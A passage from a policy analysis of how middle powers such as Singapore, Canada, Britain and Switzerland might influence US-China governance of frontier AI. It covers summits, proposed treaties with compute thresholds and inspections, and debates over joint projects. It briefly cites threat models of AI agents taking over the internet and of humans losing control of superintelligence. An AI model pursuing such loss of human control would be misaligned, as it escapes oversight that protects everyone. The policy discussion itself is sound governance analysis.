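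The report may still have had some influence in China. In July 2026 Brookings held a private discussion among officials and specialists, some of whom said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) now appear in Chinese AI law and guide work on tracking risks there, according to Brookings' summary. This is a rare sign that a project funded by a middle power has affected what a superpower does, but it is second-hand, and Chinese officials could have arrived at such general categories independently. Participants also thought that international forums were converging on the same list of risks, partly because of this report and the one from the UN's scientific panel.

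In April 2025, while many researchers were in the city for a machine-learning conference, Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as scientists from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* divides safety research into assessing risks, building systems that can be trusted, and controlling them once they are in use. It also identifies some research that rivals could share because keeping it secret would give neither side an advantage.

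Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped to organise the meeting, said Singapore was chosen as host because it has good relations with both East and West. He added that Singapore knows it won't build the most powerful AI itself, so it wants the countries that will build it to talk to each other. This security motive is convincing, but Singapore also has commercial reasons to keep the two sides talking, as a trading city that hosts companies from both. It may also want status, but the security and commercial motives are enough to explain why it hosted the meeting.

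Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, made a similar argument in New Delhi. According to Digital Watch, she said that small states can't dictate rules for systems that come from elsewhere, but can help turn scientific findings into policy. She compared the task to deciding how far apart aircraft must be on a runway, which took years of research, tests and simulation. Singapore planned a second edition of the research priorities within months. Her Malaysian counterpart, Gobind Singh Deo, described the new ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Malaysia set up while chairing ASEAN in 2025. He warned that standards have no effect unless some agency can enforce them.

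The *Singapore Consensus* brings the two sides into one text, which most summits since 2023 have not done on severe risks. But its participants were mostly researchers speaking for themselves, and neither Washington nor Beijing promised to fund the priorities or share any results.

### Canada's call and the G7 in Évian

Canada and France had an earlier success in bringing a reluctant United States into an international AI body, and it deserves more attention than it gets. In 2018 they proposed a body of AI experts, which became the Global Partnership on AI. When the other G7 governments were ready to join, the first Trump administration held out, arguing that the body might burden American companies. It joined in May 2020. Canada and France's persistence was probably only part of the reason, since American officials openly said that they wanted to counter China's influence over AI. The partnership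 dealt with responsible use of AI in general and had no power over developers.

In a paper for a discussion that Amazon's cloud business helped to organise, the G7 Research Group (2025) credits Canada with leading the G7's work on AI since 2018. That assessment is generous, given that critics thought Canada wasted an opportunity to advance global AI governance when it hosted the G7 in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* suggests that governments were dropping multilateral safety work in favour of national AI plans.

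Mark Carney's speech in Davos in January 2026 raised expectations again. Five months later, Britain's High Commission in Ottawa hosted a discussion of the *International AI Safety Report*. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, which leaves most of the speakers unnamed, several people there wanted middle powers to form an authority over AI companies that was separate from the United States and China. One policy adviser complained that there had been little meaningful follow-up to Carney's speech, and thought that if Carney alone called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the means to back it up.

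That same week the G7 leaders met in Évian, just after Washington had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to protect against AI's risks. Carney is the politician most identified with middle-power coalitions, but within half a year of his speech he agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to a CNBC report that BetaKit cites.

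Carney had called for coalitions issue by issue, and on AI risk the obvious partner is the United States, which hosts most of the developers. But the two companies had already made this proposal, so Canada did not bring other countries to it. Emmanuel Macron worked harder at the summit, though his "trusted partners" scheme covered who could use the models.

That summer, governments instead joined coalitions led by the United States and China. On 25 and 26 June the United States held a second Pax Silica summit, where ten new members brought the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement on AI that favoured growth. According to Brookings, many members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. No Western country joined, and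 some participants in the Brookings discussion thought it was for show.

Middle powers tend to accept such American-run frameworks because they have built none of their own, as Brookings argued in September. France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, but the EU joined in June. A state worried about being cut off has more to gain from joining an existing framework than from a share in one that does not exist yet.

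### Britain's G20 year and the Geneva summit

At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI with human oversight, safety built into the design, transparency and strict bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI* reports that he did so despite strong American opposition to international oversight. India also formed a technology alliance with Australia and Canada at the summit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20*.

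Three months later, India had a chance to put those principles into the declaration of its own summit, but the declaration did not mention safety. India may have tried and failed, or it may have preferred a declaration that many countries, including the United States, would sign. The compact went no further than a speech, which required little of India.

Cooperative language is normal at the G20. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) describes a study that found no language of competition, race or rivalry about AI governance in 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips during those years, so the documents are a poor guide to what the members were doing.

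The G20's latest text makes Britain's task harder. In September 2026 every member backed American principles that favour existing regulators over new ones, and rules against demonstrated harms over rules against hypothetical risks (TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026)). Catastrophic loss of control is still hypothetical, so an opponent could quote the principles against almost any rule on it. Korea, Japan, France and India backed them, but so did China, Russia and the other European members, which makes this support weak evidence of any one country's position.

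Britain takes over the presidency after the leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Krasodomski wants it to focus on preventing a loss of control, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to promote cooperation among middle powers more broadly. These think-tank recommendations don't show what the government plans. When the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced work with other middle powers in April, she added that nobody should see it as weakening the "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, Reuters reported. Given that reassurance, Britain will probably avoid proposals that Washington dislikes. However, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that relying on closeness to the United States looks less and less sensible.

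Some narrower subjects might suit the G20 better than a general declaration. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought progress at the UN would depend on American and Chinese cooperation on specific problems, such as incidents with open-weight models or the reporting of AI risks in the financial system. The G20 began as a meeting of finance ministers, so a British proposal on financial risks would at least reach officials who know the subject.

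Switzerland will host the next summit in the Bletchley series, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its government settled the broad outlines of the summit in August 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Switzerland has an advantage over France as a host because it has long experience of hosting talks between rivals and has no frontier developer to promote. An early sign that it is acting as a broker would be a draft that names a severe danger and that both American and Chinese officials are willing to discuss. The United States chairs the G7 in 2027, so the Geneva summit and Britain's G20 are among the few large meetings that year where a middle power will control the agenda.

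### The companies' proposal to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of powerful AI. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, soon agreed. The four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's follow-up article, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

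They were under pressure. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press they suspected the companies also wanted public favour and a chance to write their own safety rules (PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)). Donald Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

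The companies were asking for something they couldn't arrange among themselves, and the American president had dismissed it, so a middle power might have seen an opening. But the people who wanted a slowdown mostly looked to the superpowers. In June, Anthropic had already tied any pause to an agreement between the United States and China (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

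One advocate at the Ottawa event had a different impression after a trip to California. Staff at several frontier companies had apparently said they did not trust the American government to act in good faith and wanted middle powers "to step up to the plate". This is an anonymous account of private conversations, so the public statement with 1,200 signatures should count for more. The two accounts are compatible, since an employee might ask Washington for help while hoping that someone else will act if Washington doesn't.

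### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI with each other several times since 2024, and middle powers have provided some of the rooms.

| Meeting | What came out of it on AI, by public accounts | Known part of a third country |
|---|---|---|
| Officials, Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on risks, with no joint text | Switzerland was the venue |
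| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Peru was hosting APEC, a forum of Pacific economies |
| Trump and Xi, Busan, October 2025 | Little beyond trade and chips | Korea was hosting APEC |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI, with incident notification to be discussed | Not known |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in major military decisions | Not known |

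Peru and Korea were hosts because it was their turn to chair APEC, which is not evidence that they mediated. Korea went slightly further by preparing an APEC initiative on AI, which the United States and China both endorsed even though Trump left before the leaders' session. The initiative covers adoption, skills and infrastructure. Korea has not yet persuaded both countries to endorse a text on severe AI risks.

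The Washington meeting produced less than some headlines implied. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) led with the new channel, which analysts in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought might be the most important result. But according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026), the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, reported "no specific new AI developments", and Trump wanted to leave regulation as it was. The two governments still had to decide how to notify each other of incidents.

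Accounts of Shenzhen differ even more. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on minimum safeguards. The columnist Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), judged that "nothing of significance was agreed". All three could be right if the leaders accepted a principle in conversation and left the details for later. Bessent is describing his own president's achievement, so his account needs confirmation from a published text.

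The principle resembles the one on nuclear weapons that governments had endorsed at Korea's 2024 conference on military AI. The resemblance does not show that Korea shaped the terms, because China did not endorse the conference text, the United States had made the same promise two years earlier, and Joe Biden and Xi repeated it in Lima without any visible help from Seoul.

A third country could still have acted as a go-between. The press accounts of Washington and Shenzhen don't identify one that carried messages or suggested wording, but short news stories about a summit rarely would. In 1993, Norway hosted talks between Israelis and Palestinians for months before the public heard about them. If Singapore or Switzerland is doing something similar on AI, the officials involved have good reason to keep quiet for now. A government that wanted status from such a role would eventually disclose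 it, so continued silence will be stronger evidence against mediation in a few years than it is today.

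## What analysts' models say middle powers can achieve

Analysts disagree about whether middle powers could get the United States and China to accept limits on frontier AI. Some have designed a treaty through which middle powers would force both superpowers to stop, while others think such plans waste what little influence these countries have. They disagree largely because they make different guesses about how fast AI will improve and how the superpowers would react to pressure.

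### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) examines what could happen if governments fail to agree on preventing artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that would far outperform people at almost every intellectual task. If AI took over most AI research, the country with the best AI would also improve it fastest, so its lead would keep growing until nobody could resist it. The United States and China would therefore race to build ASI. One of them might win permanent dominance, the losing side might attack first, or people might lose control of the AI.

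Middle powers can neither win the AI race nor stop it on their own, but they can ally themselves with one superpower and hope it respects their sovereignty afterwards. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the Vassal's Wager. For the wager to succeed, the superpower has to win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war, and then respect its ally's sovereignty even though the ally could no longer force it to. Suppose the chances of these four conditions, each given the ones before it, are 60, 80, 80 and 70 per cent. These figures are invented and fairly generous, but they put the chance of meeting all four conditions at only about 27 per cent.

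Although the wager has a low chance of success, it is a mistake only if a better option exists. A neutral country would face the same war and the same loss of control, and might have even less say over the winner.

Chatham House views alignment with a patron more favorably and describes the UAE as "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because the UAE used its capital and energy to bargain for access to American AI. However, the June 2026 cut-off also applied to the UAE. This supports the claim that a patron may disregard its allies, but it is much weaker evidence about how a patron with overwhelming power would act, since Washington soon reversed the order.

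The most doubtful assumption is that the lead will keep growing. AI already speeds up AI research, and Dario Amodei gave this as one reason when he called for a slowdown (Wagman, 2026, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*). But the best open-weight models are still only about half a year behind in cyber capabilities. If rivals can keep copying the leader, its advantage may never become permanent.

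### A treaty that middle powers would start

The same researchers then designed a binding treaty to give middle powers an alternative to the wager. It would work roughly as follows.

1. Governments sign, but the treaty takes effect only once its members have at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. Early signatories therefore don't have to confront a superpower alone.
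2. Members accept limits on dangerous AI research, along with inspections to check that everyone keeps to them.
3. Members stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and restrict the AI services they buy from them. As the coalition grows, staying out costs a country more suppliers and customers.
4. If any country crosses one of the treaty's red lines, all members impose the matching penalty together. The penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation.
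5. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The designers hope that the superpowers will eventually have more to gain by joining than by racing. The first to join could badly damage the other, which would then face the rest of the world alone.

The EU and India could probably meet the treaty's threshold for entry into force on their own, since together they have a little over a fifth of both the world's output and its population. Without India, the EU would have to recruit many large developing countries. India would therefore have great bargaining power over the terms, and it has objected for decades to treaties it considers unequal.

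Delaying the treaty until enough states have signed addresses one problem from the earlier calculation of when a state signs, because a government's signature matters more if the treaty can't start without it. But the conditions become much harder to meet once the treaty is in force. Washington could offer a single member lower tariffs or more chips to leave. The treaty could punish members that left, but that would make governments more reluctant to join. Members would also have to restrict their own use of American AI, even though they protested when Washington cut off their access in June.

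Timing is an even bigger difficulty. The designers accept that a superpower may put up with almost any sanctions to get ASI if it thinks ASI is a few years away. Economic pressure would therefore work best early, before most governments are frightened enough to apply it. The right of self-defence is meant to cover the later period, but the same researchers had argued in an earlier paper that a middle power's nuclear threats against AI development would be "exceedingly shaky", because the red lines would be vague and the only response would be catastrophic. A coalition threatening war over a training run would have much the same problem.

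### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would start with the superpowers, the United States and China, and later take in as many countries as possible. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) built with present methods to lead to human extinction.

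The agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. At the chip speed assumed earlier for Korea, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level, so a secret project would have to hide far more chips to get there sooner. Members would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these would let a developer train an equally capable model with less compute.

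The middle-power treaty could borrow the MIRI draft's inspection rules, but the two differ over which states start the agreement and which make its decisions. In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council can change the rules, and MIRI's *Summary* says the council's members will be "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect those two to bring in nearly every other state with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or with sanctions if necessary. The council may expand to include states with particular leverage over AI development. A chip supplier such as Korea might therefore win a seat, which would appeal to a government that wants international standing.

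The thresholds would appeal to it much less. The ban starts at a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk, and a hundredth of the level in Korea's law. Mistral could not train another model like its largest ones, and a cluster of 26,000 H100s could pass the limit in little more than a day. Unlike most proposals for frontier rules, this one would stop middle powers' own companies from training models above the limit, while American companies could keep using the stronger models they already had. For a government that has promised its voters third place, that is close to the freeze described earlier, and the government would have no vote on lifting the ban.

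Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when such a limit should end. None of the eight older treaties he surveys sets out conditions for ending it entirely. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation decides what would make further development safe. He assumes that NATO's members and China sign, which covers France but leaves out Korea, Japan, India and the UAE. He also imagines that a signatory might leave because a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit. A middle power outside the agreement could therefore break it up by continuing to build data centres, even if it never reached the frontier.

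Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. MIRI's *The Coalition* explains why rivals might join anyway by comparing ASI to the threat from Nazi Germany, which brought Churchill and Stalin together. Such an alliance depends on leaders seeing the danger in the same way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest under certain conditions, so a race isn't inevitable. Whether those conditions hold depends on what leaders believe, which game theory can't establish.

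Wagman, who once ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, suggests a less demanding pact. The superpowers would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on which development steps to slow or pause if those signs appeared. They would need enough monitoring to make cheating risky, but they wouldn't have to trust each other. Middle powers already have testing institutes that could help define and measure the warning signs.

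### Would a shared frontier project help?

A third group wants middle powers to build frontier models together. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by the Oxford Martin School, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that countries without such models must either rely on American or Chinese suppliers, who can withhold AI or impose bad terms, or go without it and fall behind. The group includes Yoshua Bengio, who is concerned about the risks of advanced AI.

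Some analysts call the countries concerned "bridge powers" and give five reasons why a joint project could succeed. The partners could pool their compute, attract researchers home and share specialised data. They could also bet on methods that don't depend on matching American scale, and sell reliable AI to industries that need more assurance than they get now.

The talent argument is weaker than it sounds. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That total includes people who left for American laboratories years ago, and it doesn't show how many would return. The compute argument is also incomplete. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and the EU 5 per cent, and they concede that keeping up would probably take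 much more investment. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts expected American spending on AI infrastructure at over $300 billion in 2025.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), published after the June cut-off, examines what real independence would require. According to *The Future's Not Set*, a reply by the blogger guywj, Leicht argues that it would take a $500 billion coalition project able to withstand American pressure, and that anything smaller would be self-deception. The blogger praises the essay but worries that it amounts to a case for doing nothing. A cheaper option would be for coalition members to stay a few months behind and release their models openly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht doubted that Washington would tolerate this, because American companies would have only about four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it.

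A successful project would give its members more influence over an agreement but make them less willing to sign one. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, a state signed if 2 + 100Δp was greater than 10q, where Δp is the fall in the chance of disaster and q is the chance that the limit binds the state's own developers. A shared frontier laboratory might raise q to 0.9, in which case the state would sign only if the agreement cut the chance of disaster by more than seven percentage points. That is a large reduction, though it is easier to achieve when the state controls one of the few frontier laboratories.

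The precedents in the blueprint serve different purposes. At CERN, European governments share the cost of physics experiments and publish the results, while Airbus competes with Boeing for customers. A project like CERN could concentrate on safety research and give inspectors a laboratory to learn in. Abecassis and colleagues also want the project to sell to industry and to "track or even surpass" the frontier, which is closer to Airbus. The project would probably add another competitor to the AI race unless the founding governments accept a binding limit on it from the start.

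### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment describe four possible futures, based on the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", their name for how far the best systems are ahead of free or inexpensive ones. In their Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has the means and the motive to restrict access to its best models. Judging by their names, the other three futures fit the remaining combinations as the table shows.

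Carnegie's advice is mainly about access and growth. The last column is an inference about what each world would mean for a safety agreement.

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | A middle power's likely interest in an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Strong, since a few foreign companies create most of the danger, but it may prefer to bargain for access |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Strong, but limits would have to cover its own companies too |
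| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Mostly indirect, as the price of a better tier |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Weak, with more time to agree on tests and standards |

The world in late 2026 doesn't exactly match any of these scenarios. If models improve quickly, a gap of about half a year may separate a model that can break into a bank's systems from one that can't. Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the two variables affect each other and that the world may move from one scenario to another. Their most general advice is to find a chokepoint in the supply chain, which they consider valuable in almost every future.

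Other analysts doubt that the American lead will last. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes America's chance to shape how frontier AI spreads as narrow and probably shrinking. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) builds four scenarios based on how much it costs to enter the market and whether models become interchangeable. In one, companies lead in separate niches and there is no single frontier. A treaty with one compute threshold would work badly in that scenario, because a small specialised model could be the most dangerous of its kind.

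### Leicht's objection

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) argues that middle powers can't steer frontier development and that safety advocates should stop asking them to. The EU's AI Act is the main attempt to influence foreign developers through domestic law. Leicht concedes that the safety chapter of its code of practice is an effective tool, but he expects enforcement to collapse once it becomes a real burden, because an American developer can ask Washington for help. He also doubts that the Act's transparency rules add enough to California's to justify the effort.

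He is even more doubtful about international agreements. The UN has no power to stop a major state from doing what it wants, and he cannot see an American government letting other countries dictate its AI policy. He praises the middle-power treaty, which he attributes to the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, for being honest about what success would take. But he thinks governments could not be persuaded to accept it, because it offers no way to back out and rewards any member that defects. He calls it a threat to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure, which is harsh given that the scheme begins with trade controls.

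Leicht also thinks the opportunity has passed. Rules that reach foreign companies through a large market work best when mid-level officials write them quietly and companies adapt before politicians notice. AI is now a matter for heads of government, and Washington watches closely for foreign rules on American companies.

His point about credibility concerns safety advocates more than governments. In the United States, he argues, opponents can portray AI safety as a European import. In middle powers, advocates ask governments to use their limited influence for the good of the whole world, and have been reluctant to support new data centres or national models for fear of adding to the AI race. Governments then stop listening to them on subjects where they could help. He recommends that they work on defences against misuse, on protecting economies whose jobs and income move to American AI companies,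 and on preventing conflicts as AI spreads unevenly. If this made middle powers stronger, he adds, they might one day influence AI development after all.

Leicht has been clearer about which strategies will fail than about which will work. His *Import Imperatives* recommends buying frontier AI from several suppliers and keeping weaker models at home as a backup. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) urges middle powers to compete at adopting AI. Leicht has since suggested that Europe's industrial data and skills could give it leverage over American AI labs. Caffarra (2026) replies in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that tying European factories to those labs would only deepen Europe's dependence.

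### How well the replies hold up

The best reply to Leicht is that some middle powers control parts of the AI supply chain, and he partly accepts it. In *The Awareness Gap*, he wrote that the Dutch could restrict exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, though he considered it a desperate move. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* adds Taiwan and Korea to the countries that could delay a superpower's AI programme, but predicts that the superpowers would replace them within "a handful of years". A delay of a few years might leave enough time to negotiate if ASI is close, but if progress is slow, it mostly gives the superpowers a reason to build their own factories.

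Governments may also prefer to use this leverage for something other than a safety agreement. Because the United States needs middle powers to beat China in AI, Forethought, a research group, advises them to offer their help in return for a share of the gains. That could be sensible for Korea or Japan, but they would be helping to speed up AI development.

Schwab and colleagues present arguments for and against the idea that the EU can use access to its market to change how companies build AI worldwide. Developers rebuilt their data systems to satisfy European privacy law and then used those systems everywhere. One argument is that an AI company could instead sell the same model worldwide and simply give European customers more paperwork. The counterargument is that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for Europe would be expensive. For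 frontier safety, the counterargument is stronger, provided that the EU enforces the rules.

Testing is a more modest option for middle powers. Schwab and colleagues accept that no middle power acting alone could write a treaty that binds frontier laboratories, but think these countries can build the testing institutions such a treaty would need. They also found that almost none of the existing testing bodies have the power to act on their findings. An institute could tell a negotiator that a model had crossed a threshold, but would have to rely on someone else to stop it.

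*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) is more optimistic about Korea, Singapore and India. It describes them as swing states that help bring rival systems closer by hedging, aligning selectively and carrying norms between them. Carrying norms can be brokerage in the strict sense, and Singapore's work on shared research priorities comes close to that. Hedging and delay may serve a state's interests very well, but a government that uses them to postpone a safety agreement is hindering the agreement rather than brokering it.

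NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that the task of building safety frameworks now falls to middle powers because the superpowers have chosen rivalry. Middle powers may be needed for this task, but that doesn't give them the means to do it. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, makes the more practical suggestion of building small partnerships around what each country already does well.

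The main claims rest on very different amounts of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No middle power can build frontier AI alone | Shares of compute and spending, and the record so far | No much cheaper method appears |
| A patron may abandon its allies | The cut-off of June 2026 | A brief episode predicts conduct when far more is at stake |
| Chip suppliers could delay a superpower | A few companies make essential parts | Their governments would accept the losses for the sake of safety |
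| A middle-power coalition could force a halt | No comparable case | Members stay united and the superpowers give in |
| The superpowers could lead a halt | They have begun to discuss AI | Both come to see ASI as a threat to themselves |
| Safety advocacy costs its supporters credibility | Leicht's own observations | Voters and officials would like the same limits better from another source |

The last of these may already be out of date. Finke cites surveys suggesting that the American and British publics would support limits on AI development. Eight months after Leicht's essay, the heads of the largest American laboratories called for a slowdown themselves, which makes it harder to dismiss the idea as European.

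His prediction about European law is easier to test. If the EU's AI Office orders an American company to change or withdraw a frontier model and the US government objects, either the EU or the US will have to back down.
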